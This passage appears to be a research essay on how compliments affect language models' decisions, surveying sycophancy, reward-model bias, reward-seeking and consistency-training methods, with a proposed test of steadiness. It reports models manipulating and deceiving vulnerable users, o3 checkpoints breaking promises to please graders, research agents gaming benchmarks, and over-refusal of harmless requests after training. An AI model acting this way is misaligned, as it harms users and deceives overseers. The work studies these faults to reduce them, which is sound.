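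For example, suppose a compliment raises a model's compliance from 50% to 60% before refusal training, an odds ratio of 1.5. The training then cuts the odds of compliance to about 23% of their former value, with or without praise. Compliance falls to 19% without a compliment and 26% with one, the same rates as in the 2026 Wharton study. The starting figures are invented, but they show that refusal training could ignore praise and still produce the Wharton result, by leaving an older effect in place. The result doesn't require a reward model that favours giving in to praise.

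### What do raters and reward models prefer?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave early evidence that human preferences reward agreement. They used 23 features of paired answers to predict which answer people had preferred, and were right for 71.3% of new pairs. Other things being equal, people somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. They also favoured truthful answers, so the two preferences conflicted when the user was wrong.

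More recently, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a small tilt when they scored how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three collections of human judgements.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

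Leaving out ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. The 55% in the example above is therefore realistic, though these figures include cases where the user was right. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, more agreeable answers had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Whether preference data favours flattering someone who is wrong seems to depend on who does the rating and what they are asked to judge.

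A reward model can still exaggerate what people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy. A language model rewrote answers to make them more sycophantic while changing as little else as possible. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time. Four reward models chose it no more often than people did, but three LLM judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

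The reward models weren't good at this task, since they disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of the pairs, but overall they didn't favor sycophantic answers more than people did. The sycophantic answers also mixed agreement with compliments, so the results don't show which of the two the judges preferred. One answer, for example, told the user that they were "absolutely right to ask" and praised their "insightful question".

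The judges' preference matters because developers also use language models to score answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a judge whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the judge's instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down. The effect was modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Values picked at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

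Shapira and colleagues tested whether a bias in the scores predicts how behaviour changes. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's own answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions.

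The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. With more answers to choose from, sycophancy increased on questions where the reward model scored endorsement above correction and decreased on the rest. This may help explain why preference training had mixed effects in Yang and colleagues' models. If correction scores higher on most questions, training can reduce sycophancy on average while increasing it on the others.

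These studies all examine how answers treat the user's opinions. None of them compared a reward model's scores for the same answers with and without praise from the user, which is the comparison needed for the last term in the formula. A tester could easily do this by scoring a compliant answer and a refusal to the same request, once after a compliment and once after a matched control, and measuring how much the gap between the two scores changes. A separate test could compare a reply that gladly accepts a compliment with one that politely corrects it, to see whether the reward model gives higher scores to accepting praise.

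### Training on users' approval

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 shows how users' approval can enter training. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

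OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before the release. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and went ahead. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began fully withdrawing the update on Monday.

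OpenAI's assessment is an early one and doesn't include a test of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal by itself. But the signal could plausibly favour agreement, because the person rating the answer also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, partly because they believe the mistakes in those prompts.

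A thumbs-up used in training can change a model's weights and make similar answers more likely in future conversations with anyone, while a compliment typed in a chat changes only the text the model is responding to. The GPT-4o incident is evidence that rewarding approval in training can make a model more eager to please, but not that GPT-4o complied more after a compliment.

Training on approval can also teach a model to treat some users differently from others, as a model with a weakness for praise would have to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained to get good feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone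 else.

The cue there was vulnerability, not praise, and real users may react differently from simulated ones. But if users who praise a model were more likely to reward it for bending its rules, the model could learn to bend them for those users in particular. A test that averaged over all users could easily miss this.

### Pleasing a grader

Some models learn to aim for whatever earns a high score from their grader, the program that evaluates them. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model aiming for a high score acts the same as one trying to do what its developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their graders.

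The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. For the other, they said the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over its developer's. The researchers trained other pairs on documents that set the grader against users or European law.

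They applied this method to four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, which had not included safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. The models had therefore become more sensitive to graders in particular.

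The same thing happened with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete the work only by breaking the promise. An early checkpoint broke it 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

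A model that tries to please its grader won't necessarily respond to a user's compliments. The grader is an automated process that scores the model's work, and compliments from the user don't usually affect the score. The later checkpoints chose what the grader would reward even when users wanted something else, so a strongly reward-seeking model might respond less to compliments than other models. If it treated flattery before a forbidden request as a sign of a test, it might refuse more firmly.

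Seeking reward and pleasing users could overlap in ordinary chat, where reward often depends on whether people like the answers. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might follow rules of thumb for satisfying users in chat but reason explicitly about graders when it writes code. But a compliment mostly shows that the user liked an earlier answer, and the model would still need a reason to expect a better score for granting the next request. The experiments cover a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, so they provide little evidence about how reward-seeking works in conversation.

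The researchers have made models that could help test the connection. To validate their method, they trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version favoured the group it was trained to please, although the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader in three other sets of tasks. A tester could give all three the same borderline requests, with and without compliments. If training a model to seek users' approval creates a weakness for praise, compliments should affect the user-pleasing version most.

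The invented documents could also cover praise. One copy of a model would learn that graders reward helping friendly users, and the other that graders penalise giving in to flattery. If compliments then made only the first copy more compliant, the model would be yielding because it expected a reward.

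## How could a model be trained to stay steady under praise?

A model that is steady under praise makes the same decisions whether or not the user compliments it, unless the compliment contains relevant information. It can still thank the user, reply in a friendlier tone and learn from being told that an answer worked. None of the training experiments below tested praise by itself, but several made models less likely to follow other irrelevant cues, and developers could adapt their methods to praise.

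*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training models to be self-consistent, gives a general form for goals like this:

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for all *x*

For praise, *x* is a request, *g* adds a compliment to it, and *f* picks out the part of the reply that should stay the same. *f* should cover only the decision (whether the model helps, which faults it finds, or what mark it gives), because if it covered the whole reply, the model could never say "thank you". *g* should add only praise that carries no information, such as "You're a genius", and not "The answer key agrees with your last reply", which is evidence that the reply was correct.

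A model's replies vary at random, so the goal is to keep its overall rate of compliance the same with and without praise, not to control each reply. A steady model would not show a gap like the one between 19% and 26% in the 2026 Wharton study. It could still comply too often, for example 26% of the time in both cases.

### Training a model on its own plain answers

The most direct method is consistency training, which teaches a model to answer a prompt with an irrelevant cue as it answers the same prompt without it. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, developed the version that later researchers built on. Adapted to praise, it would work like this:

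1. Give the model a plain request *x* and save its answer *y*.
2. Add a compliment to the request, which makes a new prompt *x*′.
3. Train the model to give the saved answer to the new prompt, by minimising loss = −log P(*y* | *x*′).
4. Repeat this with many requests and many compliments.

The loss is small when the model is likely to give its plain answer despite the compliment. For example, if the plain answer is a refusal and the model has a 74% chance of giving it after the compliment, the loss is about 0.30. If training raises that chance to 81%, the loss falls to about 0.21. The plain answer comes from the model itself, so nobody has to write an ideal one.

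Training could start with a request that the model should refuse, such as "Explain how to make lidocaine at home." The model declines to give a recipe but explains what the drug does and how to get it safely. A second prompt adds praise before the same request: "You explain chemistry better than any teacher I've had." Training then makes the model more likely to give its original response to the second prompt.

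In a request for ordinary help, a user asks whether a cover letter is ready to send, and the model replies that it isn't, because the second paragraph names the wrong company. The new prompt repeats the request but also calls the model the sharpest editor the user has ever worked with. Training makes the model more likely to point out the same mistake when it answers the new prompt.

A developer needs to pair praised requests with both the refusals and the compliant answers that the model gives to the unpraised versions. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request 81% of the time without praise. If the developer trains on all of those answers, the loss will be lowest when the model also refuses 81% of the time after a compliment. If the developer keeps only the refusals, the loss will be lowest when the model always refuses after a compliment, even though it still sometimes complies without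 one. The model would have learned to treat praise as a reason to refuse, and it might then refuse harmless requests that include praise.

The saved answers also never thank the user, because the prompts they reply to contain no compliments. A model trained only on them might learn to ignore compliments. A developer could prevent this by adding a short, natural thank-you to some of the saved answers and leaving the rest of each answer unchanged.

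### When the original answer is bad

Consistency training teaches the model to repeat whatever it does without the cue, including its mistakes. If the model overlooks the wrong company name and calls the letter ready, training teaches it to give the same verdict after a compliment. Praise then no longer changes the answer, but users get bad advice whether or not they praise the model.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found this problem in models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. In models that were already sycophantic, the method based on saved answers raised sycophancy by an average of 10.0 percentage points, and a version that matches internal activations raised it by 18.8 points. The first result varied so much between runs that it could be due to chance, but the second was clear, since sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs.

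But consistency training isn't harmful in general. The same two methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by about 49 and 55 points. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking takes many forms and is easily disrupted, while sycophantic replies follow a stable pattern of validation and praise.

Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in base versions of Llama 3.1, but had almost no net effect in versions that had been through post-training. Africa and Mani therefore recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and repeating the safety tests afterwards. A developer training a model to stay steady under praise should also check the saved answers and discard the bad ones before training on them.

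### How well does consistency training work?

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to ignore one cue, a user's suggestion that a particular answer was correct. Before training, suggesting a wrong answer made the model choose it 23 percentage points more often. This training reduced the effect to 3 points. Training the model on its own answers without any cue reduced it only to 16 points.

The training also helped with cues that the model hadn't been trained to ignore. The average effect of eight such cues fell from 43 points to 27, but the results varied widely. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the model's rate of changing a correct answer fell from 50% to 17%, while the effect of a wrong argument in the prompt fell only from 67 points to 59. None of the cues was praise, so it is unclear whether the training would reduce the effect of compliments by a lot or a little.

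The protection was broader when the wording varied. With 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, among other variations, the average effect of the other cues fell by 37%, compared with 20% when the researchers used only one version. A developer who trained a model on a single compliment would probably get similarly narrow protection.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to both wrong suggestions and disguised harmful requests. They also developed the version that matches activations. It compares what happens inside the model as it reads the two prompts and minimises

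loss = average of ‖*h*(*x*′) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

*h*₀(*x*) is the original model's activations on the plain prompt, and *h*(*x*′) is the activations of the model in training on the prompt with the cue. The average covers every layer and all the text that the two prompts share at the end. If a compliment comes before a request, training makes the model process the request as though the compliment weren't there.

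The researchers first checked that this could work by copying activations from one prompt to the other, without training. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised the share of questions on which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%.

They then trained separate versions of each model for sycophancy and for harmful requests. The table shows the results for two of the five models.

| Model and measure | Original | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
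|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B: avoids sycophancy | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B: answers disguised harmful requests | 76.4% | 11.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B: answers harmless requests that look harmful | 97.1% | 89.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: avoids sycophancy | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: answers disguised harmful requests | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: answers harmless requests that look harmful | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

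Both versions worked about equally well against sycophancy. Training on answers was much better at stopping harmful replies, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in the last row. Those requests were meant to look suspicious, so most users would see fewer needless refusals. The training for harmful requests used only prompts the model had refused when they were plainly worded, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would help. This is another reason to include ordinary-help pairs in training against praise.

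One of their example prompts comes close to flattery, asking the model to play a boastful genius who can't resist a challenge and then to give instructions for making a drug ingredient. Gemini refused directly after being trained on answers, but after being trained on activations it stayed in character while withholding the instructions. A developer worried about coldness might prefer the in-character refusal, although training on activations was less reliable overall.

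The experiments also show why the saved answers should come from the current model. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own answers, it scored 89.1%.

### What does the model learn?

A model could resist compliments because it has learned to distinguish relevant ones from irrelevant ones, or only because it has learned to give less weight to certain kinds of text in certain places. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found evidence for the second explanation. They used four methods to train two small models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B."

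All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong hints, but they reduced the following of correct hints by about as much, so the models got no better at telling the two apart. For most combinations of method and model, the drop was 1.1 to 1.4 times as large for correct hints as for wrong ones.

Praise may be easier to handle in training than a suggested answer. "I believe the answer is B" reads the same whether B is right or wrong, so a model can tell a good hint from a bad one only if it can already work out the answer. Empty praise such as "You're brilliant" is worded differently from useful feedback such as "The answer key agrees with your last reply", so a model could learn to ignore the praise and use the feedback. But if training included only empty praise, the model might learn to ignore both.

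The position of the hint also mattered. Every training hint came before the question. When the hints came at the end of the prompt instead, the methods based on activations and attention removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. A model trained on "You're brilliant. Can you help me with this?" might therefore still be swayed by "Can you help me with this? You're brilliant."

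Placing the training hints in several parts of the prompt made one method, training on saved answers, also work for hints at the end. But in Llama 3.1 8B, it halved the benefit for hints at the start. A developer may need to add varied examples rather than just spread the same number over more positions.

One of the four methods suits praise particularly well because it matches how often the model gives an answer instead of matching the answer's text. It rewards the model for giving the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it. For praise, a developer could reward the model for refusing a request equally often with and without a compliment, and leave it free to thank the user. This is closer to the goal than training the model to copy a whole answer, but it requires many replies to each request. Gupta and colleagues used 256 samples per question.

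*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes another variation, in which a "teacher" copy of the model receives the plain question and a "student" copy receives the question with a misleading suggestion. The student learns from its own attempts instead of only from saved answers. A developer could use this method for praise by including the compliment only in the student's prompt.

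### Training a model to accept good reasons

A model that never changed its position would be steady under praise, but it would also ignore a user who had found a real mistake. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between how sycophantic open-weight models are and how readily they accept useful new information. The comparison included versions with instructions or steering meant to reduce sycophancy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that sycophancy and accepting useful information use overlapping parts of a model, which may explain why reducing one often reduces the other.

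Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to do both. They had two models discuss trivia questions, with one trying to persuade the other through logic, emotion or claims of credibility. At each turn they generated several possible replies, so that each discussion branched like a tree. They scored each reply by

score = 1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0 + the scores of all the replies that follow directly from it

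The best replies therefore led the discussion towards correct answers, whether the model held firm or gave way. The researchers trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies, using equal numbers of examples where the model should hold firm and where it should give way.

They compared this balanced training with training on only one kind of example. In half of the test discussions the model started with a correct answer and faced pressure to drop it. In the other half it started with a wrong answer and heard the correct one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

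| Training | Correct after pressure to drop a right answer | Correct after hearing the right answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist made it very bad at accepting corrections. It also didn't help the model keep its right answers, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. The same training helped two smaller models keep their right answers, but it also made them much worse at accepting corrections.

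A test that measured only resistance could have missed this, because the model that had learned only to resist looks best by that measure. On a separate test of misinformation, it accepted false claims 15.1% of the time, compared with 22.7% after balanced training and 60.8% without training.

A developer could adapt this method to praise by putting compliments in both kinds of example. In one, the model correctly says that a cover letter names the wrong company, and the user replies, "You're so good at this, but I'm sure it's fine." The model should stand by its answer. In the other, the model has misread the letter, and the user replies, "You're so good at this, but look at the second paragraph again. It does name the right company." The model should check the letter and correct itself. Because the compliment is the same in both, the model can succeed only by attending to whether the user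 also gives a reason to reconsider.

It is less clear how well this would work for refusals. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that one of their trained models changed its answer mainly when it considered the alternative more plausible. A compliment doesn't make a wrong date more plausible, so such a model should ignore it. But unlike a trivia question, the choice of whether to help with a dangerous request has no answer key, so the developer would have to score those examples by a written policy.

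### Changing the model's character

Another approach is to change the model's general character so that it is less inclined to please. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) does this with persona vectors, the directions used in preventative steering. It covers evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. According to Lambert, the method automatically finds a trait's direction from only a plain-language description, then uses the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

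Developers can also use such a direction to monitor the trait during a conversation, or subtract it while the model runs. Preventative steering helped Qwen models keep refusing under social pressure that included praise. Subtracting general warmth is risky, though, because it made Claude harsher.

Steering against a direction for the effect of praise might be more precise than steering against one for sycophancy. Researchers could find this direction by comparing a model's activations after compliments and after matched controls. They would also need to test steering along random directions at the same strength, as *Playing Devil's Advocate* did for sycophancy.

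Character training instead changes a model's personality through examples. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used roughly ten first-person statements to describe each of 11 personas, such as "sarcastic", "loving" and "flourishing", a character who tells hard truths. A larger model followed these statements as it answered prompts, and the researchers trained smaller models to prefer its answers to their own. The smaller models then wrote 10,000 reflections on their character and held 2,000 conversations with themselves, and the researchers trained them further on this text.

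The second stage made the personas more stable. In one test, a model continued a conversation that began with an ordinary reply from its untrained version, which could pull it back to its old way of responding. The test measured how well a classifier could identify the persona from the model's next reply. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier's score rose from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B when the models had been through both stages.

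Maiya and colleagues measured how recognisable and coherent the personas were, but didn't test them with praise. Their results are evidence that training can make a model's manner of speaking persist, but not that it keeps the model's decisions steady. A model could sound candid throughout a conversation and still grant a forbidden request after a compliment.

They also conclude that only a deliberately malicious persona noticeably reduced the models' abilities. But in their own results, Qwen's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one. These drops are several times the margin of error. A persona meant to be honest could therefore make a model less accurate, and a developer should check for this.

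For praise, one of the statements might be, "I appreciate a kind word, but it doesn't change what I think of someone's work." Training on this statement alone might produce a model that recites the principle whenever anyone compliments it. The examples should show the model thanking people briefly and then giving the verdict it would have given without the praise.

### What developers say they want

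Large developers already have written standards that call for some of this steadiness. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to flatter users and says that it doesn't want the model's sense of security to depend on approval. It also wants Claude to resist psychological pressure meant to unsettle its values or sense of self. OpenAI writes in its Model Spec that the assistant is there to help users, not flatter them, and that the facts in an answer shouldn't change with how a user phrases a question.

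These standards mostly concern flattery that a model gives, but the principle that a model's behavior shouldn't depend on approval or phrasing would also cover praise it receives. The standards are the companies' goals, and models don't always meet them. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when the company released its overly agreeable update to GPT-4o.

Testers can derive test cases from a written standard. For example, they can test "approval shouldn't affect the model's judgement" with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user approves of the model. The results would show how closely a particular version of the model follows the standard.

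### Letting AI systems search for a method

A good test would also let developers automate much of the search for a training method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy. The agents read earlier research, proposed methods, trained a model for about 30 minutes at a time and used the test scores to decide what to try next. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

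Of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is close to consistency training. In two runs with the full system, the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's scores and perfect scores. The tests measured only whether the model gave in to a user's stated belief, so they don't show whether it also became steadier under praise.

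The agents beat the best proposals from experienced researchers on all seven faults for which researchers had submitted any, although the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. Chen and colleagues point out that such agents need a benchmark to improve against, and there appears to be none for praise.

A test of praise should include several kinds of task and keep some of them hidden from the person or AI developing the method. Methods that the agents developed against a single benchmark didn't work well elsewhere, and the agents sometimes cheated, for instance by building training data that imitated the test.

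### A test of steadiness

A test of steadiness needs to detect both models that give in to praise and models that have become cold or suspicious. The six situations in the table would together cover most of these faults.

| What the user writes | What a steady model does |
|---|---|
| Lavish praise, then a borderline harmful request | Refuses as often as after a matched control |
| Honest thanks for a good answer, then a harmless request that sounds risky | Helps as often as after a matched control |
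| Praise of the model's judgement, then weak work to assess | Finds the same faults and gives the same mark |
| Praise together with a valid correction | Corrects its mistake |
| "The answer key agrees with your last reply," then a similar problem | Uses the information and keeps its method |
| A compliment with no request | Accepts it briefly, without gushing or suspicion |

The test compliments should come from many different people, and testers should exclude from training both these compliments and whole types of praise. A model trained on compliments about its intelligence might resist new ones on that subject but still be swayed by "You explained that so patiently." Gupta and colleagues recommend stating whether a test uses new questions or new kinds of cue, and the same distinction is useful here.

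Testers should also vary how sincere the praise seems. Sincere praise would follow a good answer and mention something the answer did well. Strategic praise would be extravagant, unrelated to anything the model had done, and placed just before a request. A steady model should make the same decision in both cases, although it may reasonably respond more warmly to sincere praise.

The compliments should appear before the request, after it and in earlier messages. Jhaveri and colleagues recommend testing models after different histories of success and failure, so some training conversations should include several solved problems and others several rejected answers. A compliment might affect a model differently when the model has just failed three times.

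The test also needs a margin for how much change still counts as steady, because a small test can show no significant effect even when praise has a sizeable one. If a model complies about 19% of the time and the margin is 2 percentage points either way, testers would need about 3,000 independent conversations in each condition to get a 95% interval that narrow.

Praise could cause large changes even if its average effect is near zero. If it raised compliance by 20 points for half the requests and lowered it by 20 points for the other half, the average effect would be zero. Testers should therefore run each request many times and report the typical size of the change, regardless of direction, alongside the average. Random variation makes this figure larger than zero even for a perfectly steady model, so testers should compare it with the same figure calculated from two sets of runs without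 praise.

A model that refused every request would pass any test that measured only whether praise changed its behavior. Gupta and colleagues had a similar problem when one of their trained models answered D to more than half of the questions, which made it look resistant to hints about other letters. Testers should therefore report every measure of steadiness alongside how often the model helps with harmless requests and how accurate its work is.

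To check whether the training has made the model cold, people could compare its replies to honest thanks from before and after the training, without knowing which are which, and say which they would rather receive. They could also count the replies to honest thanks that accuse the user of flattery or manipulation, which should be close to zero. When obvious flattery comes before a harmful request, mentioning the tactic may be reasonable, but a plain refusal is enough.

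Finally, testers should repeat the whole test after any later training. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmless examples for only 125 steps, all of them became more likely to follow misleading hints, including the original models without consistency training. A model could therefore pass a praise test in one version and fail it in the next, even if nobody meant to change how it responds to praise.
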